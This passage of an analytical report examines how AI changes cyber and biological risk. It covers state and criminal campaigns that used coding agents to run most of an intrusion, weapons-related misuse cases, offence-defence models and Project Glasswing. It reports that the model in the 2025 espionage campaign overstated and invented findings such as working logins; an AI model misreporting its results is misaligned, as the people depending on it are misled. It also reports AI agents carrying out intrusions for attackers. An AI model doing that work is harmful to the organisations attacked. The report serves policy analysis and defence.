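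Both statements fit the evidence. A model that can get through Zero Energy on its own should also be able to get through many networks with weaker controls, provided it can gain a foothold. The NCSC expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks, which agrees with Irregular's finding on evasion, but detection helps only if someone responds before the attack is over.

The NCSC advises organisations to start with the systems that anyone on the internet can reach. It says they should disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online, patch the rest within hours instead of days, and watch continuously for signs of an intruder. They should take offline any old systems that can't be patched or monitored, and until then assume that an attacker may already be inside. The NCSC also recommends stronger login methods, such as passkeys, and tested backups.

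This advice is not new, as the NCSC acknowledges, but it is now more urgent. The NCSC thinks any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and it expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. Its emphasis on basic precautions also fits the real attacks it has seen. A week earlier, it had described a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, all of which exploited already well-known kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

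## What attackers have been seen doing with AI

AISI tested models on simulated networks with no active defenders, whereas records of real attacks show how people have used models against organisations that were trying to keep them out. Most of these records come from the companies that sell the models, which can see what a customer asks for but often not what happens afterwards. The records can show that attackers use AI, and sometimes how much of the work it did, but they can't be used to measure uplift because there is no control group.

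### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on companies and governments. It attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

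Anthropic estimated from the volume, speed and pattern of the group's requests that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the most important steps and decided which stolen data to keep. Their share of the work depends on how it is measured. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Measured by time, the person did about 3% or 4% of the work in that example, compared with the 10% to 20% that Anthropic attributes to people overall.

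If the model did 80% to 90% of the work a human team would otherwise have done, the same people could have run five to ten times as many operations. That is probably an upper limit, because a model can generate a lot of activity that a skilled person would have skipped. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. The attackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

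Security researchers outside Anthropic doubted that the attack had been as autonomous as the company described, and complained that they could not check. The company's report names no victims and includes no indicators of compromise, traces that other organisations could have looked for in their own records. The attackers mostly used standard, freely available security tools, so it was also unclear how much of what they achieved was new. It is hard to judge uplift from a handful of successes among 30 targets, because nobody knows how many of those targets a good human team would have breached.

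These objections cast more doubt on the 80% to 90% figure than on the basic account. Anthropic had direct access to the group's conversations with the model, and it later found other attackers working in much the same way.

### From one group to many

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, the spies' way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including criminals and lone individuals.

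One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The group used AI at every stage, including to replace its tools when security products began to detect them. Defenders have gained time by learning to detect attackers' tools, but Anthropic warns that AI could remove much of that time.

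Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, the criminals went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

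Anthropic writes that even a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators. This claim of uplift rests on the judgement of the company's investigators. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, so some of these thefts might have happened without AI. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and it warns that they are not typical of misuse.

### 832 banned accounts

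In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared the users' requests with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Most of the users wanted help with preparation. About two-thirds (560) used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers in a network they had already entered. Over the year, requests shifted somewhat towards work inside a victim's network. Requests to identify user accounts there rose by 8.9%, and requests for help with phishing, which uses messages to trick people into giving access, fell by 8.6%.

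Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depended on the user's intent and skill, up to 35 on how much the model and the product could help with the request, and up to 30 on the actual or potential harm. Claude graded the users' technical skill. In the first six months, 33.5% of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher, and in the second, 56.1% did.

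If the accounts were split roughly evenly between the two periods, chance can't explain a difference that large. Attackers may have become only slightly more dangerous, though. About a third of accounts were above the boundary for medium risk in one period and just over half in the other, so the boundary must lie near the middle of the range of scores. Many accounts probably scored close to it, and a modest general rise in scores could have moved many of them above it.

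The study offers some evidence that AI is making up for a lack of skill. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The gap might have been much wider before AI, but the study has no figures from that time. The study also mostly records what people asked the model to do, and a request for malicious software doesn't show that anyone used it successfully.

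### Who gets counted

All 832 accounts belonged to people who used Anthropic's models, were caught by Anthropic, and left enough detail for the researchers to classify their actions. If any of these conditions changes, the results can change even if attackers behave as before.

Better detection could produce almost exactly the rise in Anthropic's study in the share of caught attackers who are dangerous, even if the attackers themselves didn't change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers use a company's models in each half of the year, and that 300 of them are dangerous both times. In the first half, the company catches 60 of the dangerous attackers (20%) and 119 of the others (17%), so 34% of those caught are dangerous. In the second half, it gets better at detecting serious attacks and catches 150 of the dangerous attackers (50%), but still 119 of the others. The dangerous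 share rises to 56%.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they think much of it is real because more users were asking for help inside victims' networks. This is reasonable, but better detection could also have led the company to find more of those users.

The sample probably leaves out some of the most capable attackers. Those who hide well are less likely to have their accounts banned, and people who use only open-weight models don't appear at all. Anthropic's figures are therefore a poor guide to how many attackers use AI or whether that number is growing.

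Investigators who start from the victim's side can miss attackers' use of AI because it often leaves no visible trace in the records of an attack, according to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026). Sophos, which sells security software, could show AI use in one case only because the attackers had left their development tools on a device it could examine. It concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

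### Patches rise first, then attacks

Official British accounts of the number of attacks changed during the autumn of 2026. On 22 September, Martin (2026) covered a warning from an NCSC official in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The article reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that "a comparable rise in cyberattacks has not yet been observed". The quoted words are Martin's, not the official's.

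On 3 November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not by then seen attackers exploit vulnerabilities at a rate that matched the growing number of discoveries. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

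These statements conflict less than they seem to. Most of the period covered by the November statement came after 22 September. The earlier statement also compared attacks with patches, which had increased so much that attacks could rise a great deal without keeping up. Horne mentioned that developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month.

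The November statement also covers only AI-assisted attacks. Their number can rise while the total number of attacks stays the same, if attackers who used to work by hand switch to AI. Neither Martin's report on the NCSC's statement nor *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), in which the agency's chief technology officer quotes it at length, gives a figure for the rise.

The NCSC reported that AI agents had tried to find and exploit weaknesses across organisations' internet-facing systems in quick succession, and had put some services out of action and broken into others. Attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost, but none of the weaknesses were new, and the agents' tools provided no ability that a typical attacker lacked. As Martin reports, the NCSC also found the attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that later tools might be stealthier.

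This is mainly evidence that AI increases the number of attacks each person can carry out. It also matches the NCSC's 2025 judgement that AI would almost certainly lead to more attacks on systems without the latest patches by 2027. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a summary of security industry research, came to a similar conclusion in August.

Counts of serious incidents are a poor measure of AI's effect. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reports that the NCSC handled 204 such attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. At that time, no AI agent could complete an attack on AISI's simulated networks. The rate then held at about four a week until the spring of 2026, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), while models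 improved quickly. Something other than the ability of the best models must have caused much of the earlier increase.

### The attack on the European Commission

On 22 October 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, detected an attack on its computer systems. It disclosed the attack on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" and confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool.

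The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). It affected payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services. Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand. *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that the spokesperson would not identify the attackers, estimate the scale of the attack or confirm that it was over.

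The incident shows that attackers have used AI against a large institution with its own security service, but it doesn't show how much the AI contributed. "AI-generated" could mean that an agent ran the whole operation or that a person used one for part of it. The length of the disruption is also a poor measure of the attackers' success, because the Commission took several applications offline as a precaution. The Commission had already disclosed two other incidents that year, in January and March, so a breach there was not extraordinary.

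Evidence about the tool itself is somewhat stronger. Politico named a free hacking tool that runs on commercial AI models, and Martin reports that the FBI warned about it a week before the Commission's announcement. The FBI found that criminals and state-backed groups were using it, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in less than three hours.

### Weapons work in Anthropic's records

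Anthropic's September report also describes people who used Claude for weapons-related work. Six cases concerned conventional weapons or the supplies and intelligence that support them. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to help develop guided weapons. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had produced a working weapon. The case shows that AI can replace some of the labour in a weapons project, but building and testing remain difficult.

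The report's five biology cases are harder to interpret. All involved working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services:

| Research | What Claude did | Effect of Anthropic's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a virus to change how it spreads and avoids immunity, planned at a military institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
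| Studying how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Limited the work to weaker models |
| Studying how a family of viruses avoids the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Cataloguing and improving venom molecules, with the stated aim of finding medicines | Helped build the catalogue and the design software | Let most of it through |
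| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports | Let most of it through |

The amount of help varied widely. For the animal virus, Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and mainly clerical, and the research was still at an early stage. The complete grant application probably saved the applicant much more time, but it doesn't show that they could do the experiments any better. None of the cases includes a comparison with what the same scientist would have done without Claude.

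Anthropic did not establish that anyone was trying to make a weapon, and says it does "not assert that they intended harm". It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. All five projects were dual-use. Finding out how a virus avoids the immune system can help someone design a vaccine or make the virus more dangerous. The grant application that Claude drafted was explicitly about weakening a virus.

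Some details looked suspicious. The users had hidden their locations, one project had links to a military institute, and the scientist redesigning toxins asked Claude to describe some of them vaguely. But hiding their locations is weak evidence of intent, because any scientist in those countries would have to do so to use Claude. The request for vague descriptions is harder to explain, although it could reflect ordinary secrecy about unpublished or state-funded research.

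Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that it was impossible to tell what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. He pointed out that all the pathogens were existing public health threats, and that the US military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops. To judge a project, he would want to know the scientists' earlier publications, institution and funding, and any other evidence that the country had a weapons programme. Another specialist, who was not named, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate scientists seeking the same help that their American and European colleagues already had.

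Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with finding and publishing the cases, but noted that it had done so voluntarily and that no US government policy required companies to assess such risks.

The outside experts' caution seems justified. The cases are good evidence that scientists doing potentially dangerous research want to use the best AI models and will break a company's rules to do so, but weak evidence that anyone has used AI to develop a biological weapon. The selection problem also applies here, because Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for using Claude from an unsupported region. It might never have noticed a scientist doing the same work from a supported region.

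Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, but Anthropic doesn't say how many raised concern.

### Why harm may lag behind capability

Attackers need time to adopt new technology. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that one state-sponsored group was working through AI agents. Ten months later, it reported that criminals and individuals were doing the same. Ready-made software can shorten the delay. The tool that Politico linked to the Commission attack came out in July 2026, and the NCSC says the rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September.

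Most attackers also don't have the newest models. None of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, except for one case in which someone covertly copied a model's abilities. The company restricts who can use Mythos and limits what Fable will do. Real attacks in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if many attackers had a model like those that solved AISI's hardest network.

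An attacker with an excellent model may not need its full ability. If old weaknesses and stolen passwords still work, attackers have little reason to look for new vulnerabilities. Criminals also have to make money from what they steal, and negotiating a ransom or finding a buyer may take longer than the break-in. In that case, AI can speed up attacks much more than it increases criminals' income.

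The public also learns about attacks late. The Commission took four weeks to disclose the October incident, and Anthropic took about two months to publish its account of the 2025 espionage campaign. Spies try to go unnoticed for years, so some of the harm from 2026 may not be known until much later.

In biology the delay could be far longer, because laboratory work is slow and few people want to cause mass harm. Taken alone, three years without an attack would be compatible with an annual risk as high as 63%, because even at that risk about one three-year period in 20 would pass without an attack. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but that judgment has to rest on other evidence.

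### What would count as evidence

For cyberattacks, the most useful evidence would be a count of all successful attacks, whether or not anyone had identified AI in them. Insurers, police and incident investigators could each supply one, and if their counts agreed, it would be less likely that a change in detection or reporting explained any rise. It would also help to compare attacks that AI makes much easier with crimes it hardly affects, such as bribing an employee for access. If only the attacks that AI makes easier increased, a general rise in crime would be a poor explanation for the increase.

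Researchers would also need to count attempts separately from successes. If AI doubled the number of attempts but the chance of success halved, the number of breaches would stay the same. A flat number of breaches would be good evidence of low uplift only if attempts were flat too, and if capable open-weight models had been freely available long enough for attackers to adopt them.

Evidence about individual attackers could show whether AI is replacing skill. Suppose police arrested an untrained person who had broken into well-defended companies, and the person's conversations showed that a model had solved each problem. A few such cases would prove that AI can replace skill, and a steady increase would suggest that this was becoming common. If most people arrested for AI-assisted attacks were experienced hackers, that would suggest that AI was mainly speeding up those who were already capable.

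In biology, investigators can learn from conversation records what a person asked and whether the model answered correctly, but seldom what happened in the laboratory. For that, they would also need to examine notebooks, purchases and materials. The strongest evidence of uplift would be a dangerous project in which a model had corrected mistakes that would otherwise have stopped the work. If people with access to a good model kept failing at the same points as people without one, that would count against a large effect.

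## The argument that defenders gain from the same capabilities

A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, and some companies argue that defenders will gain more. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) makes the most confident case. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser, and had just fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in it. It wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". (In this debate, "zero-day" often means any flaw that the developers don't know about, whether or not attackers are using it.)

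Anthropic argues that the abilities that make its models dangerous also make them useful for repairing important software and writing new software with fewer flaws. It expects defenders to win in the long run, after a risky transition. The security specialist Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), but only on the assumption that defenders can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

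### Five premises

Schneier's condition is one of several on which the argument depends. Written out in full, its premises are:

1. The skill that finds a flaw also helps to fix it.
2. Defenders get the capability before attackers do, or use it better.
3. Developers fix the flaws that defenders find.
4. The fixes reach the systems that people use.
5. Defenders remove flaws faster than developers write new ones.

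There is good evidence that AI can fix flaws as well as find them. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. AI identified 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%. If all the patched flaws were among those identified, AI fixed about four in five of the flaws it found. But some flaws are hard to fix. For example, a software patch for a hardware flaw may slow the machine down or be impossible (Lohn, 2025, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*). If AI became much better at finding such flaws, attackers would probably gain more than defenders.

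A developer can give defenders a lead by letting them use a model before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Defenders may also be able to use the same model better. Lohn points out that they can scan all the software on their own network with as much computing power as they can afford, whereas an intruder who tried this, or sent the software elsewhere for scanning, would risk discovery. This advantage doesn't extend to open-source software, which attackers can study on their own computers.

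*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that having a better model than the attackers no longer helps defenders much once models approach the best possible performance at a task. The outcome then depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence, and the paper suggests that in biology it may favour attack.

Finding flaws creates work for whoever has to fix them. Mozilla warned other software makers that they might need to set everything else aside to fix flaws, as its own team had done. Mozilla's success suggests that a well-staffed company can keep up, but many widely used open-source programs depend on a few contributors with little time. AI can also help them write patches, though according to Lohn, writing patches has historically taken much less time than installing them.

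The most serious doubts are about whether fixes reach the systems people use. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government finding that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Updates are even slower on systems that control industrial machinery. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations using such systems patched them at least once a month.

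Murphy and Stone think that low spending on security has made some economic sense until now. Skilled attackers were scarce, and a small company could reasonably hope that none would bother with it. If AI makes each additional attack cheap, small companies lose that protection. Murphy and Stone expect many of them to invest in defence only after serious damage. Lohn is more hopeful about small organisations, because AI could give them expertise they can't afford to hire, and they have fewer systems to protect. Both views can be right, because a company may choose not to use a tool that is available and affordable.

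It is also uncertain whether defenders can remove flaws faster than developers write new ones. AI speeds up programming, so there will be more code to protect, and Bengio and colleagues warn that coding assistants can introduce flaws. According to Synthesis's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), a summary of Mozilla's post, the company's optimism depends on software remaining simple enough for people to understand. Attackers could regain the advantage if AI makes flaws more complex faster than it gets better at finding them.

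### A hundred flaws

The theory behind the argument is older than the current models. The offence–defence balance is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with how much defenders must spend to stop them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this balance changes with the amount both sides spend, whereas earlier writers had usually treated it as a fixed ratio.

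They compare defence to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border achieves little because the attacker can go round it, so spending twice as much to cover the whole border makes the wall far more than twice as effective. In software, the flaws are the gaps an attacker could get through, and the defender closes each one by finding and fixing it.

Suppose that a program has *N* flaws, that attackers find *A* of them at random, and that defenders find and fix *D* of them. As long as neither side finds more than *N*, the average number of flaws attackers can still use is

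*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

If a program has 100 flaws, attackers find 10 of them, and defenders have already fixed 60, attackers are left with about four usable flaws (10 × 40/100) instead of 10.

This assumes that everyone installs the fixes. If only half of users do, attackers can still use those four flaws against everyone, and about six more against users who haven't updated. Those users are no safer than before, and may be worse off, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. If attackers learned about all 60 repaired flaws this way, they could use up to 64 flaws against anyone who hadn't updated.

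The formula also shows what happens if AI makes both sides equally better at finding flaws:

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws left to attackers, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, more effort on both sides helps attackers, because each side mostly finds flaws that the other has missed. Once defenders have found more than half of the flaws, further effort helps defenders, because attackers increasingly find flaws that have already been fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. In this model, better AI can make software less safe for a time, even if the software eventually becomes much safer.

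Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is an exception to this pattern and probably favours attackers at every scale. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping a missile and both sides fire ten, one missile gets through on average. If both fire 100, ten get through. Interceptors that sometimes miss can't provide complete protection. Software that many users never update has a similar weakness, because finding more flaws doesn't protect those users.

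### How many flaws are left?

Holley's claim that the defects are finite is correct for any fixed version of a program, but it isn't enough to show that defenders will win. If the program in the example had 10,000 flaws instead of 100, fixing 60 of them would leave attackers with an average of 9.94 of their ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the security researcher Eric Rescorla made this objection in 2005. He argued that attackers are unlikely to find the same flaws as defenders, so defensive searches remove few of the flaws that attackers have found. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that this can be true when both sides find only a small share of the flaws, but they disagree with him about what would happen if tools became good enough to find most flaws.

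Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, but this doesn't settle whether defenders gain, because the total number of flaws is unknown. One rough way to estimate it is to have two teams search independently. If each finds 100 flaws and 50 are the same, there are probably about 200 in all, but if only one is the same, there may be about 10,000. This calculation assumes all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are much easier, both teams will tend to find those, and the estimate will be too low.

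AI could lead attackers and defenders to find more of the same flaws, particularly if they use the same models. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their formula that the two searches are unrelated, but they show that a correlation would favour defenders. In the original example, about six of the attackers' ten flaws were among the 60 that defenders had fixed. If similar tools raised that to nine, attackers would have only one left. Defenders therefore have some reason to prefer that attackers use a familiar model rather than one that searches differently.

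The formula also leaves out time. It counts a flaw as harmless if both sides find it, even if attackers find it months earlier and use it until the fix arrives. It also assumes that developers add no new flaws. If defenders found and fixed 60% of existing flaws each year, and developers then added 60 new ones, a program with 100 flaws would drop to 40 and return to 100 every year. If AI-assisted programming doubled the new flaws to 120 a year, the number left after each round of fixing would rise over time from 40 to 80. But if AI also raised the share that defenders fixed to 80%, that number would settle at 30. Both increases seem possible, and nobody has measured them well enough to say which will be larger.

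### One way in, but many steps

People who think AI favours attackers often argue that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. In the example with 100 flaws, if defenders had fixed 90, attackers who found ten at random would still have about a two-in-three chance of having at least one they could use. Lohn gives a similar example, in which a defensive AI agent that has blocked a million methods of attack can lose to a weaker agent that knows only a thousand, if one of the thousand is not among the million. That can't happen if the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one does, so the outcome again depends on how much their findings overlap.

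But a flaw usually only gets an attacker into the network. The attacker then has to move through it, gain more access and reach something valuable, and defenders may notice at any step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes ten steps and defenders have a 10% chance of stopping it at each one. A single attempt would succeed about 35% of the time, and an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If AI raised the defenders' chance to 30% at each step, the attacker's chance over five attempts would fall to 13%. If AI also let the attacker make 100 attempts, the attacker's chance would rise to 94%.

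Real attempts are not independent, because each failure can show defenders the attacker's methods. Lohn also notes that more attacks give more chances to trace the people behind them. Attackers who don't care which organisation they break into have a further advantage, because they can spread their attempts across many targets and only need to find one with weak monitoring.

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine common arguments that hacking favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considered how AI might affect each. The effects often go in both directions:

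| | How AI could help attackers | How AI could help defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Less skilled people can use advanced methods | Small organisations can set up defences as well as large ones |
| Speed | Slow preparation, such as finding flaws, takes less time | Testing and installing updates takes less time |
| Scale | Each attacker can run more attacks | Defenders can investigate more alerts |
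| Computing power | Agents can work inside a network with less outside contact | Defenders can run larger models on their own systems |
| New weaknesses | Attackers can deceive the AI agents that guard a network | AI can replace people who make careless mistakes |

Lohn suspects that defenders have more to gain from speed in one respect, because attackers already act quickly when a flaw becomes public and defenders are often slow to install the fix. But defenders can't move as fast as the technology allows, because their systems have to keep working. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many industries. An attacker whose tool fails can often try again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI security tools are hard to adopt in critical industries because there are no standard ways to check their quality,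 and that attackers don't have this difficulty.

Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence, partly because the balance can refer to the cost of attacks, how many succeed or how much damage they do. AI could increase the number of successful attacks on small companies while making the best-defended ones safer. Defenders can also limit the damage by keeping the most dangerous systems off the internet, though they lose the convenience of a connection.

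*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) describes an earlier attempt by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to work out when publishing knowledge that both sides can use helps defenders more than attackers. Publication matters less to a side that would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and it helps defenders less if solutions are difficult or expensive to spread. Publishing software has often favoured defence, but they tentatively expected the release of increasingly capable AI models to favour attack.

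### Attack and defence in a 15-minute contest

One experiment has compared AI attackers and defenders directly. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, held 23 matches between two AI teams on a Hack The Box platform. Each team received an identical vulnerable machine, which one agent tried to secure while another tried to break into the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

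The researchers compared how often teams broke in with how often they defended successfully, using increasingly strict definitions of defence. The p-values compare each kind of defence with the rate of break-ins:

| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.02 |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
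| Did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

Defence had a clear lead on the loosest measure. When defenders also had to keep their services running, attack was slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. Only three of the 11 matches with a winner were won by capturing one of the opponent's flags.

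Balassone and colleagues interpret the stricter results, in which defenders had to keep services running, as near-parity between attack and defence. The data do not establish this, because they are consistent with anything from a 14-point lead for defence to a 22-point lead for attack. The 46 results also contain less information than 46 separate contests would, because both teams in a match faced the same kind of machine.

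The comparison depends heavily on how success is defined. Patching one flaw is an easy standard for a defender, since others may remain. Requiring a patch, uninterrupted service and no intrusion is a much harder standard than the attackers had to meet. If the only requirement had been that the opponent didn't get in, defence would have succeeded on 33 of the 46 machines (72%), although some of those attackers may have failed through their own mistakes.

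The conditions also affected the result. Defenders had full control of their own machine from the start, while attackers had only the address of their opponent's machine, and 15 minutes was too short for many multi-stage attacks. People sometimes had to redirect agents that got stuck. Alias Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches works, makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper's summary ends with a call for defenders to adopt tools of that kind. The model dates from May 2025, long before any agent had completed an attack on AISI's simulated company networks.

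A contest like this is a good way to compare the difficulty of breaking into a machine with that of securing it, because both sides have the same model, the same target and the same amount of time. It can also reveal practical problems, such as patches that stop a service from working. But it can't show whether defenders will get new models first, or whether they will remove flaws faster than developers add them. The agent that wrote a patch also installed it immediately on the only machine that needed it, whereas a software company has to wait for thousands or millions of users to update. Attackers in the contest also couldn't abandon a difficult target for an easier one.

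Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that real organisations patch more slowly and have older systems. They propose adding some of these obstacles to future contests, for example by making each patch go through several stages before it takes effect. Researchers could then measure how long patches can be delayed before attackers gain the advantage.

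## Project Glasswing: giving defenders the model first

In Balassone and colleagues' 15-minute contest, attackers and defenders had the same model at the same time. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gave a model only to selected defenders, so it is a real test of whether a head start helps them.

DARPA's competition had already shown the year before that AI could find and repair flaws in real programs without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the August 2025 final, seven teams' automated systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update gives lower figures, 77% and 61%, which match an earlier count of 70 planted flaws that the organisers later corrected.

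*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang who led the study of novices and biology problems) reports that the systems ran for about 143 hours without human control. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. A patch earned three times as many points as proof that a flaw existed, and faster answers earned more. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task.

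The conditions were easier than in real life, because the organisers modelled most of the planted flaws on old ones and supplied test programs through which the systems could trigger them. The 54 is also a combined total, so any single system may have found fewer. The 18 flaws the systems found that nobody had planted are better evidence, and the teams supplied 11 patches for those.

All seven teams agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use. That helps developers who can't afford such tools, but attackers can download the systems too. The competition didn't show what happens when defenders get such a system first.

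### About 50 organisations at first

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026 along with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain important software. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

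Partners could use the model only for defence, which included looking for flaws in their own programs and in open-source software, and staging attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Independent researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws and often earn a reward for each one, got no access. Companies controlled from China or Russia also got no access, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

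On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these organisations' software could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October the company opened a scheme in which security professionals can apply for three levels of access, and moved Glasswing's members into it. OpenAI's similar scheme, Trusted Access, gives vetted defenders versions of its models with fewer restrictions.

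Some people doubted the reason for holding the model back. Fortune (2026) reports that some analysts dismissed such limited releases as marketing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. But it was clearly better at exploiting them. It scored 57.2 on an exploit-writing test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time. Even if Schneier is right about finding flaws, that alone would not make the model safe to release.

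### Thousands of flaws, 75 patches

Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model, which flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical.

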